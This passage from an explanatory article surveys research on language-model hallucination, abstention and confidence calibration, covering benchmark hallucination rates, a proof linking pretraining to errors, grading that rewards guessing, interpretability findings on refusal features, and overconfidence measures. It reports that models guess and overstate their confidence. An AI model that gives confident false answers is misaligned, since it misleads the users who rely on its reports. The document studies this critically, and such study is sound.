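The questions, the grader and the models all changed between the blog post and the news report. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed easy questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected faulty ones. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions. A newer OpenAI model has replaced a Google model as the grader.

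These changes to the test cannot explain Gemini 4's low rates, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 50% on the new version. Google's models improved, but the field as a whole did not. OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Large models from Chinese developers also differed widely on the old version, with rates of 28% for GLM-5.2 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

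A model can also have a low rate without being capable. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, but judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can store few of the specialist facts in the test, so it presumably gets its low rate by declining most of the questions.

### Why pretraining leads to false statements

The best-known explanation of why models guess comes from Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper, which opens with the example of the wrong dissertation titles. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable for a model that imitates text well, and that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

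The first part is a proof that compares generating statements with a simpler task, which is answering yes or no to the question "Is this statement valid?" Take all the plausible statements on some subject, and call the true ones V and the false ones E. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to statements in E. For the yes-or-no task, imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones drawn from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test if one adds a rule: answer "yes" when the model gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and "no" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

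error rate ≥ 2 × (share of yes-or-no answers that are wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more plausible wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the "yes" statements and their frequency in the training text. Pretraining should keep δ small.

The inequality holds because the yes-or-no answers can be wrong in two ways, both linked to generating false statements. A "yes" to a false statement means that the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate it. A "no" to a true statement means that the model gives it too little probability. If δ is small, though, the model still gives the "no" statements about the right total probability. The true ones can take up only a little of that total, so the false ones must take up the rest. The factor of 2 appears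 because true and false statements each make up only half of the test.

Birthdays make a simple example. Suppose that a model has no information about when someone was born and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the rule answers "no" to all of them. That is correct for the false statements and incorrect for the true one, so half of the yes-or-no answers are wrong. Here δ is zero, and the inequality gives

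error rate ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 = 0.9973

The actual error rate of such a model is 364/365, which is also 0.9973. If the model instead gave nearly all its probability to the right date, as it might for Einstein, the yes-or-no answers would all be correct and the inequality would not require any errors.

### Facts that appear once

How often a model is in the first position depends on how many facts its training text mentions only once. Kalai and colleagues draw on an idea from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who used the number of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample missed.

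If the training text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 of them are the only statement about that person, then removing one of the 1,000 at random has a 20% chance of removing that person's birthday from the text altogether. A new statement of the same kind is much like the removed one, so about 20% of new statements should concern a birthday that the text never gave. The model can only guess at these, because a birthday can't be worked out from a name. The paper therefore predicts that a pretrained model will give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

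Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text, which would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument does not depend on the model producing one word at a time, which they observe human speakers also do. This conflicts with the popular explanation, which Voss repeats, that models hallucinate because they are next-word predictors.

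The proof also does not show that all language models must hallucinate. A program that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text very poorly. Post-training can make an assistant somewhat more likely to give such replies, so its false answers need a further explanation.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers a score. If model B guessed at the 36 questions it declined, with a 10% chance of being right on each, it would gain 3.6 points on average, enough to overtake model A, but it would also make about 32 more false statements. Kalai and colleagues compare this with students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Developers want high scores on these benchmarks, so they favour training methods that produce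 guesses.

Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. The question would state a confidence threshold t, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 0.75, the cost is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A guess with a 0.6 chance of being right then scores on average

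0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

Under right-or-wrong grading the same guess would score +0.6. The average scores for other cases are:

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | Threshold 0.5 (error costs 1) | Threshold 0.75 (error costs 3) | Threshold 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.95 | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

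In each column with a penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. The net score in AA-Omniscience has a threshold of 0.5, because a wrong answer loses one point.

The choice of threshold can change which model looks best. If each error subtracted 3 points, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon would both score in the low forties. If each subtracted 9, Fable 5.2 would fall to about −30, and the cautious Gemini 4 Argon would lead with about +30. This rescoring is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, since the models were not told about the larger penalties and might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

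### Objections to the account

The proof gives a minimum for the errors of pretrained models. A model can make many more errors for reasons unrelated to facts that appear only once in the training text. For example, the leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed mainly at recalling facts they had encoded. The inequality allows for such failures, but counting how often facts appear in the training text will not predict them. The 20% figure for birthdays is best read as an illustration of the theory, not as an estimate for any current assistant.

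The argument about grading is plausible but hasn't been tested directly, which would require training two copies of a model that differ only in whether wrong answers are penalized. The AA-Omniscience results give it mixed support. Developers all face much the same benchmarks, so if grading were the main cause, one might expect their models to guess about equally often, but the rates range from 4% to 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index in October while declining a large share of the factual questions. A developer can evidently reduce guessing and still top a leaderboard, though this index gives some credit for doing so. It weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%.

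Penalties for wrong answers haven't ended guessing either. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). These differences almost exactly cancelled out, leaving both models with a net score of about 43. This may support the claim by Kalai and colleagues that a few tests with penalties will not outweigh the many without them. But the prompt told both models that declining was better than being wrong, and they still guessed on most of the questions they could not answer correctly. Either the instruction had too little effect or the models could not tell which of their answers were guesses. If they could not tell, a confidence threshold would not help much, because a model can apply one only if it can estimate its own chance of being right.

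Abstentions also have drawbacks. Model B would probably have correctly answered some of the 36 questions it declined, and a user who can easily check an answer may prefer a guess to nothing. A company whose assistant declines a third of all questions may lose users to a competitor whose assistant always answers. Threshold scoring lets the person asking decide how much an error matters, but most people never state a threshold, so the developer has to choose one for them.

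### Familiar names and the default refusal

Grading might explain why developers end up with models that guess, but it doesn't explain what happens inside a model when it guesses instead of declining. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers that is easier to interpret, built from "features" that each tend to become active for a recognisable concept. They then traced which features strengthened or suppressed others, and checked the result by changing those features' activity in the original model.

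The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. In a conversation between a user and an assistant, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active unless something suppresses it. A familiar name activates other features, which they call "known entity" or "known answer" features, and these suppress the refusal.

When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it recognises the name, which suppresses the refusal, and separate features for Jordan and for sport lead to "basketball". It does not recognise the name of Michael Batkin, an invented person, so it refuses to answer the same question about him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess. These features therefore suppress the refusal without supplying a fact, so the model can give an answer even when it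 has none.

This causes trouble when a model knows a name but not the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model produced a plausible title in the right field. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

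The same mechanism may explain a contrast in GPT-5's results. GPT-5 correctly dismissed nearly all the bacteria that Münch and colleagues invented. Yet on the first version of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. An invented species has an unfamiliar name, while a specialist question usually concerns a real law, drug or programming language that the model has encountered many times. If GPT-5 works like Claude 3.5 Haiku, it would decline to answer about the invented species and guess at the specialist question. The two tests also differ in their prompts and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives readers a reason not to assume that an assistant that admits it has never heard of an invented person will also admit that it doesn't know a real person's birthday.

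The evidence for the mechanism comes from a few prompts and one older model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their experiments on Batkin show that the features can cause a false answer, but not how many of the false answers in ordinary use they cause.

### Asking easy questions repeatedly

Models answer each AA-Omniscience question only once, which is enough to estimate an average over thousands of questions but not to show whether a model would get a particular question right again. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures this with questions people find easy.

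The exam has 544 prompts in families of four. The researchers built each family from a question that is simple to explain, easy to solve and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers tested 18 models and scored them both on single tries and on whether they succeeded consistently across repeated runs and closely related prompts.

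The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Each succeeded at least once in every family, but when the researchers required consistent success, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes the top score to GPT-6.2 Astra, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80.1 percentage points between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time.

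A drop of this size is roughly what occasional random slips would produce. If a model has a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries, its chance of succeeding on all four is

0.97⁴ = 0.885

A single-try score of 97% could also have come from a model that always fails the same 3% of families and never fails the others. Such a model would score 97% on consistency too, but it would not solve a problem in every family. The top five models succeeded at least once in every family, so they can solve every kind of problem in the exam but do not do so every time.

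The best model still fails about one in thirteen families of easy questions on repeated tries, which Rojas misreports as one in thirteen questions. On any single try, the best models fail about one question in 25 to 50.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, as with the mugs and the neon sign, so the exam is not mainly a test of factual recall. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% therefore does not mean that it reliably recalls 92.4% of facts, and its hallucination rate of 59% does not contradict that score.

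The method does carry over to facts, since a reader can ask for a date several times in separate conversations. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. But answers that agree can still be wrong, as Falcon-7B's consistently wrong birthdays show.

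## Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy

Asking a model the same question several times gives a rough idea of how sure it is of its answer. A single number is more convenient, and most assistants will give one on request. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) describes a model that was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It answered Geoffrey Hinton, with 93% confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno.

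That error alone doesn't show that the number is worthless. A model that is right 93% of the time when it states 93% confidence is still wrong 7 times in 100. Finding out what such numbers mean requires collecting many answers and comparing the stated confidence with how often the answers are right.

### Calibration error and AUC

Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten of them, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

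ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and three are right in each group. Accuracy is 60% in both groups, so

ECE = 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15

A reader might hope that the 90% answers are at least safer than the 60% ones, but they are right equally often. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) measures this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs and the lower in 6, and the other 12 are ties:

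AUC = (6 + 12/2) / 24 = 0.5

The model's confidence in this example is too high on average, and it predicts which answers are correct no better than chance.

A model can do very well on one of the two measures and very badly on the other. The table below keeps the same six right and four wrong answers and changes only the confidence. It also gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and stating 50% every time gives 0.25.

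| Confidence | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers and 60% on five, three right in each | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.285 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 30% on the six right answers, 20% on the four wrong ones | 0.50 | 1 | 0.31 |

A model that states 60% every time has perfect calibration here but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. The numbers in the last row are badly wrong as probabilities, but a reader who knew to trust only answers above 25% would never make a mistake.

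*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a real case that resembles the last row. A model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine of them, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have received for stating 50% every time. The estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714. The model solved 2 of the 42 conjectures it rated at 50–59% and 3 of the 8 it rated at 80–89%. Its estimates were therefore far too high to use as probabilities, but they gave some help in choosing which conjecture to try first.

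ECE doesn't show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low, so many studies also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. ECE also depends on how the researchers draw the bins and which answers they count, so values from different studies are hard to compare.

### Five ways to obtain a model's confidence

As a measure of confidence, token probabilities take the least extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. A program can use the probability of the whole answer or only of its first token. Some developers do not give access to these probabilities. For example, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) could not get them from OpenAI's o3 for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

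The main weakness of using an answer's probability to measure confidence is that the probability applies to only one wording of the answer. If a model gives 0.5 to "Washington" and 0.45 to "George Washington", its total probability for the person is 0.95, but neither figure alone shows this. Thinking text also distorts the measure, because once the model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was.

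Asking a model to judge its own answer avoids the problem of wording. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability of "True", which they called P(True). This method still requires token probabilities, plus a second run of the model. In their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers in general. The method worked better on short answers when the prompt also included five of the model's own attempts at the question. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50%. The models were also worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, presumably because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

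The third source, a stated percentage, is the only one that every reader can use directly, because it requires only a chat window. Michael and colleagues compared it with token probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama models and found it slightly better calibrated. But a stated percentage is generated text like any other, and models seem to produce it much as people do, favoring round numbers. Chat models without special training in reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases.

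Agreement among repeated answers also works without access to the model's internals. The simplest version counts how often the most common answer appears. A better one first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Washington" and "George Washington" count as the same. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, then measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form it is

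entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is a group's share of the answers. If seven answers out of ten name Prague and three name Brno, the entropy is 0.61. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.3 if all ten differ. The method needs many runs for each question and some way to decide whether two answers mean the same, often another model. It also misses any error that the model repeats every time.

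The last option is to train a classifier on the model's internal vectors. This requires access to the weights and a large set of questions with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict, from the question alone, the chance of answering it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question to the training set with the label "I know" and 10 with "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.864. On a task it had not trained for, supplying the last word of a story passage, the AUC was 0.606, and the predictions were uniformly far too low. Training on that task as well raised the AUC to 0.853. A classifier that works well on questions like those it trained on can therefore fail on others, which is a problem for a general-purpose assistant because it receives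 questions of every kind.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, compared four of these sources on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They counted the wrong answers in which a model had more confidence than it had, on average, in its right ones. The figures are percentages of all wrong answers:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
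|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 25.5 | 20.8 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 23.4 |
| Agreement | 20.1 | 32.1 | 17.1 | 53.2 | 41.9 |
| P(True) | 35.3 | 48.6 | 42.5 | 77.8 | 71.9 |
| Stated with the answer | 62.0 | 77.8 | 91.8 | 38.8 | 29.8 |

Stated confidence did worst in the three small models, and P(True) did worst in the two large ones. The P(True) result overstates the problem because, when almost every score is near 1, a few low scores pull the average below most of the others, whether the answers are right or wrong. After Xu and colleagues replaced the scores with ranks, the P(True) figures for the two large models fell to 31.3% and 35.7%. The same adjustment left the figure for the small Qwen model's stated confidence at 77.8%.

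Combining token probability, agreement and P(True) lowered the figure for the largest Qwen model to 17.0% on the ranked scores, compared with 22.7% for token probability alone. With every method, including the combination, a sizeable share of the errors still looked as certain as a typical right answer.

### How post-training affects calibration

Early models were poorly calibrated on factual questions. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated and found that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

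Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found that large pretrained models were fairly well calibrated, at least when they only had to choose from lettered options. Calibration improved with the size of the model and with examples in the prompt. It got much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because the models chose it too rarely. This is a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice results in general, since weighing up four given answers is easier than recognising that none of them is right, and everyday questions come with no options.

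Pretraining favors good calibration. If "Prague" follows a certain kind of sentence 60% of the time, the average penalty in pretraining is lowest when the model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.6. The penalty applies to tokens, but calibration seems to extend to meanings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that pretrained models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, are well calibrated when their sampled answers are grouped by meaning.

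The assistants that people use also go through post-training, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that this step made calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect in six newer open models, using token probabilities as the measure of confidence. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The chat format in the last column is the layout of user and assistant turns in which an assistant normally runs.

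| ECE | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE. Calibration worsened much more in some developers' models than in others, so the effect must depend on how they do the training.

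The kind of post-training affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one trained further on example replies were both fairly well calibrated. The third version was badly miscalibrated. It had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the one that judges preferred. Training on example replies uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, whereas DPO rewards the preferred reply without requiring the probabilities to match any frequency. If judges also prefer replies that sound sure, DPO will directly favour overconfidence. Right-or-wrong grading may also push developers towards overconfident models, because it rewards guesses.

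Much of the damage is reversible. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired a post-trained model's calibration by raising its temperature, T, which flattens the probabilities. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. They used T = 2.5, which changes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to about 0.76 and 0.24. When each question has two options, flattening never changes the ranking of answers by confidence. So if it restores calibration, the model's original probabilities were distorted but still contained information about which answers were more likely to be correct.

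*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a temperature adjustment reduced a DPO model's ECE from 0.195 to 0.113, while extra training reduced it to 0.024. When the training aimed only at a low ECE, the model drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%. A developer who advertises a low calibration error should therefore also have to report accuracy and AUC.

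### More confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the chat format does harm because it presents the answer as the model's own. To test this, they showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared in the assistant's turn in one version and in the user's turn in the other.

The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own. Averaged over the six models, the difference was 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with a stated percentage and 26.8 when the model chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. This is the opposite of what one would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users.

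In the main experiment, the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so the "own" answer was usually one the model would not have chosen. Exactly one option is right, so the four confidence levels should add up to 100%. The totals were between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The bias also appeared in mathematics problems and in questions without options, though it was mostly smaller.

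The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's own before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. A reader can do this by pasting the answer into a new conversation. The model should then give a lower and more realistic number, though 135% is still too high. This may not help much in deciding which answers to doubt, because the models' confidence didn't clearly separate right answers from wrong ones in either version.

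### How overconfident models are

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions, including science trivia, law-school logic problems and reading comprehension, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but their accuracy was 79%.

That gap of 9 points depends heavily on how hard the questions were. The researchers showed this with a test whose difficulty they could control. They gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. The models were overconfident when the guess had to fall within one year, stating 34.2% on average when the real probability was 9.6%. When it only had to fall within 20 years, they stated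 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident.

Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. For example, a model that always states 80% confidence will look overconfident on a test where it gets half the questions right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this. Its confidence on the life-expectancy questions averaged 79.8% and hardly changed with difficulty. The five models trained to reason did much better, with an average correlation of 0.94 between their stated confidence and the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six.

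Questions about obscure facts are hard, so overconfidence should be worst on the same questions where the knowledge illusion is worst. Chhikara's results on SimpleQA fit this. GPT-4o answered 35.1% of the questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.450. When it could choose from four options, it got 73.4% right and its ECE fell to 0.037. The options may have helped the model judge its own answers, or its confidence may already have been high and its accuracy rose to match. Without options, the smaller GPT-4o mini got 8.5% right, with an ECE of 0.750.

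People are also overconfident, but they were much less so than models in one direct comparison. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of yes-or-no reasoning questions to five models and to volunteers recruited online. The volunteers were right 66% of the time and expected to be right 70%. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 (GPT-3.5), although GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the volunteers.

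The volunteers and the models differed mostly in their less certain answers. Volunteers who were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, which made them about as overconfident as GPT-4o at the same stated confidence. But the volunteers gave a confidence of 50% for about a third of their answers, and 54% of these were right, so people knew when they were guessing. In GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for a 10-point drop in confidence, so at a stated 90% they would be right only about 55% to 60% of the time. The questions tested reasoning rather than recall, and all five models are now old.

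Newer models can be overconfident on one task and well calibrated on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how well models answer questions from evidence they have to search through. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated unless the evidence was buried in other material. But in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy. Most models in the study's earlier test group were overconfident, and Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap, at 29 points.

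Overconfidence depends on the task at least as much as on the model. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a group of models judged whether texts contained hallucinations. The choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15%. Two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the rest.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and some newer models were worse calibrated than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models beat the human tester, but one person's result is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

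Even in strong models, stated confidence can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to pick out a text by its author's age. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the choice was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a confidence score was more useful for identifying which model had answered than for judging whether the answer was correct. This is one unusual task, and Michael and colleagues found strong correlations showing that stated confidence can be informative on others.

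### Asking for confidence before the answer

One proposed remedy is to ask how well the model will do before it answers anything. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly. They collected the answers separately. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. Averaged over these nine groups, the ECE changed as follows, in percentage points:

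| | Confidence stated with each answer | Confidence before answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 14.5 |

The gains were largest on hard questions. For expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 48.5 to 16.1. On easy questions, the method often made calibration worse. Claude 3 Sonnet answered nearly 90% of college biology questions correctly, and its ECE there rose from 4.2 to 17.1. This suggests that the method partly works by lowering confidence everywhere, which helps only where confidence was too high. The order of the questions doesn't explain all of the gain either. When GPT-4o answered ten questions first and then estimated how many it had got right, its average ECE had already fallen to 17.9.

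An estimate that seven out of ten answers are right doesn't identify the three wrong ones. For models that think before answering, *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before thinking from confidence afterwards. Confidence beforehand should match the share of attempts at the question that would succeed, while confidence afterwards concerns the particular answer the model reached. If a model gets a question right in six attempts out of ten, its ideal confidence is 60% beforehand, but afterwards it is close to 100% for the right answers and close to 0% for the wrong ones. Asking beforehand can therefore show a reader that a topic is risky for the model, but only confidence in the finished answer can separate a successful attempt from a failed one.

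### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

These methods all assume that a model is less sure when it is wrong. That is true on average, but a model can also be confidently wrong, even about facts it can otherwise state correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

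The researchers first selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once using the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. They then asked the same questions with a new introduction. In one version, someone with a big school project asks for help with "the tricky parts". When the model now answered wrongly, they measured its certainty by token probability, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. They called an error certain if the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

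Between 10% and 40% of the errors were made with certainty in this sense. Post-training increased the models' confidence in their errors. In the pretrained Mistral 7B, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while in the post-trained version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) also tested neutral introductions, in case the oddness of the others explained the results. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B reliably gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to "create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". The prompts also differed in other ways, such as the number of sample questions before the real one, so the instruction may not have caused the change. But a user would not expect any of these differences to affect the answer.

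With natural-sounding prompts, the models gave wrong answers for 4% to 11% of the facts they had reliably recalled, and they were certain of 9% to 43% of those wrong answers. Mistral 7B was certain but wrong on about 1 in 100 of the recalled facts in TriviaQA and 4 in 100 in Natural Questions. These errors are uncommon but not random, since the certain errors under two different prompts overlapped far more than random samples of errors of the same size. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the overlap was 41%, compared with 14% for the random samples.

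The certainty figures may be somewhat too high where they rest on the first token. In another of the examples, a model changed "pentahedron" to "pentagon". If both words begin with the same token, a high probability for that token doesn't show that the model was certain of the wrong word. Semantic entropy doesn't have this weakness. By that measure, the pretrained Mistral 7B still made errors with certainty, but at lower rates, 11% instead of 18% on TriviaQA and 20% instead of 40% on Natural Questions.

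Low certainty is a good reason to check a model's answer, but an answer may still need checking when the model is highly certain. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a filter holds back every uncertain answer. If it holds back 80 wrong answers and 200 right ones, the error rate among the remaining 720 falls from 10% to 2.8%. The 20 errors that get through are the ones that looked most certain, and a stricter filter will discard many right answers before it reaches them. Simhi and colleagues found that existing filters based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on errors made with high certainty. Classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors did better, particularly when their training included extra examples of high-certainty errors, but they missed some too.

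Checking an answer against a second model may be more reliable than re-examining the first model's confidence. In the *HACK* experiments, different models that could both recall a fact seldom both got it wrong under the same prompt, and their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. When neither model can recall the fact, however, both may well repeat the same popular mistake.

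## Measuring how much readers believe a fluent answer

Readers seldom see the confidence measures that researchers extract from a model, so they usually judge how likely an answer is to be right from the question and the text of the answer. To measure how well they judge, an experimenter needs many answers and, for each one, the probability readers give that it is right, the model's own confidence, and whether it is right. If the readers' average estimate is higher than the model's accuracy, they trust the model too much. If the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and the readers' estimates don't, the model's confidence contains information about its errors that readers didn't get from the text.

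In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) collected all three from 301 people and three models that are now old.

### The calibration and discrimination gaps

Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They had GPT-4o mini, which their paper mostly calls GPT-4o, give short answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. They took each model's confidence from its token probabilities, using P(True) for the trivia. In a separate step, they had the model explain its answer. Each participant then read 40 questions with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants never saw the model's confidence, and those who rated trivia answers were told not to look anything up.

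The paper illustrates the problem with an invented case in which a model gives its answer a probability of 0.46 and a reader gives the same answer 0.95. Over many answers, one can express the difference as two gaps, using the calibration error (ECE) and the AUC:

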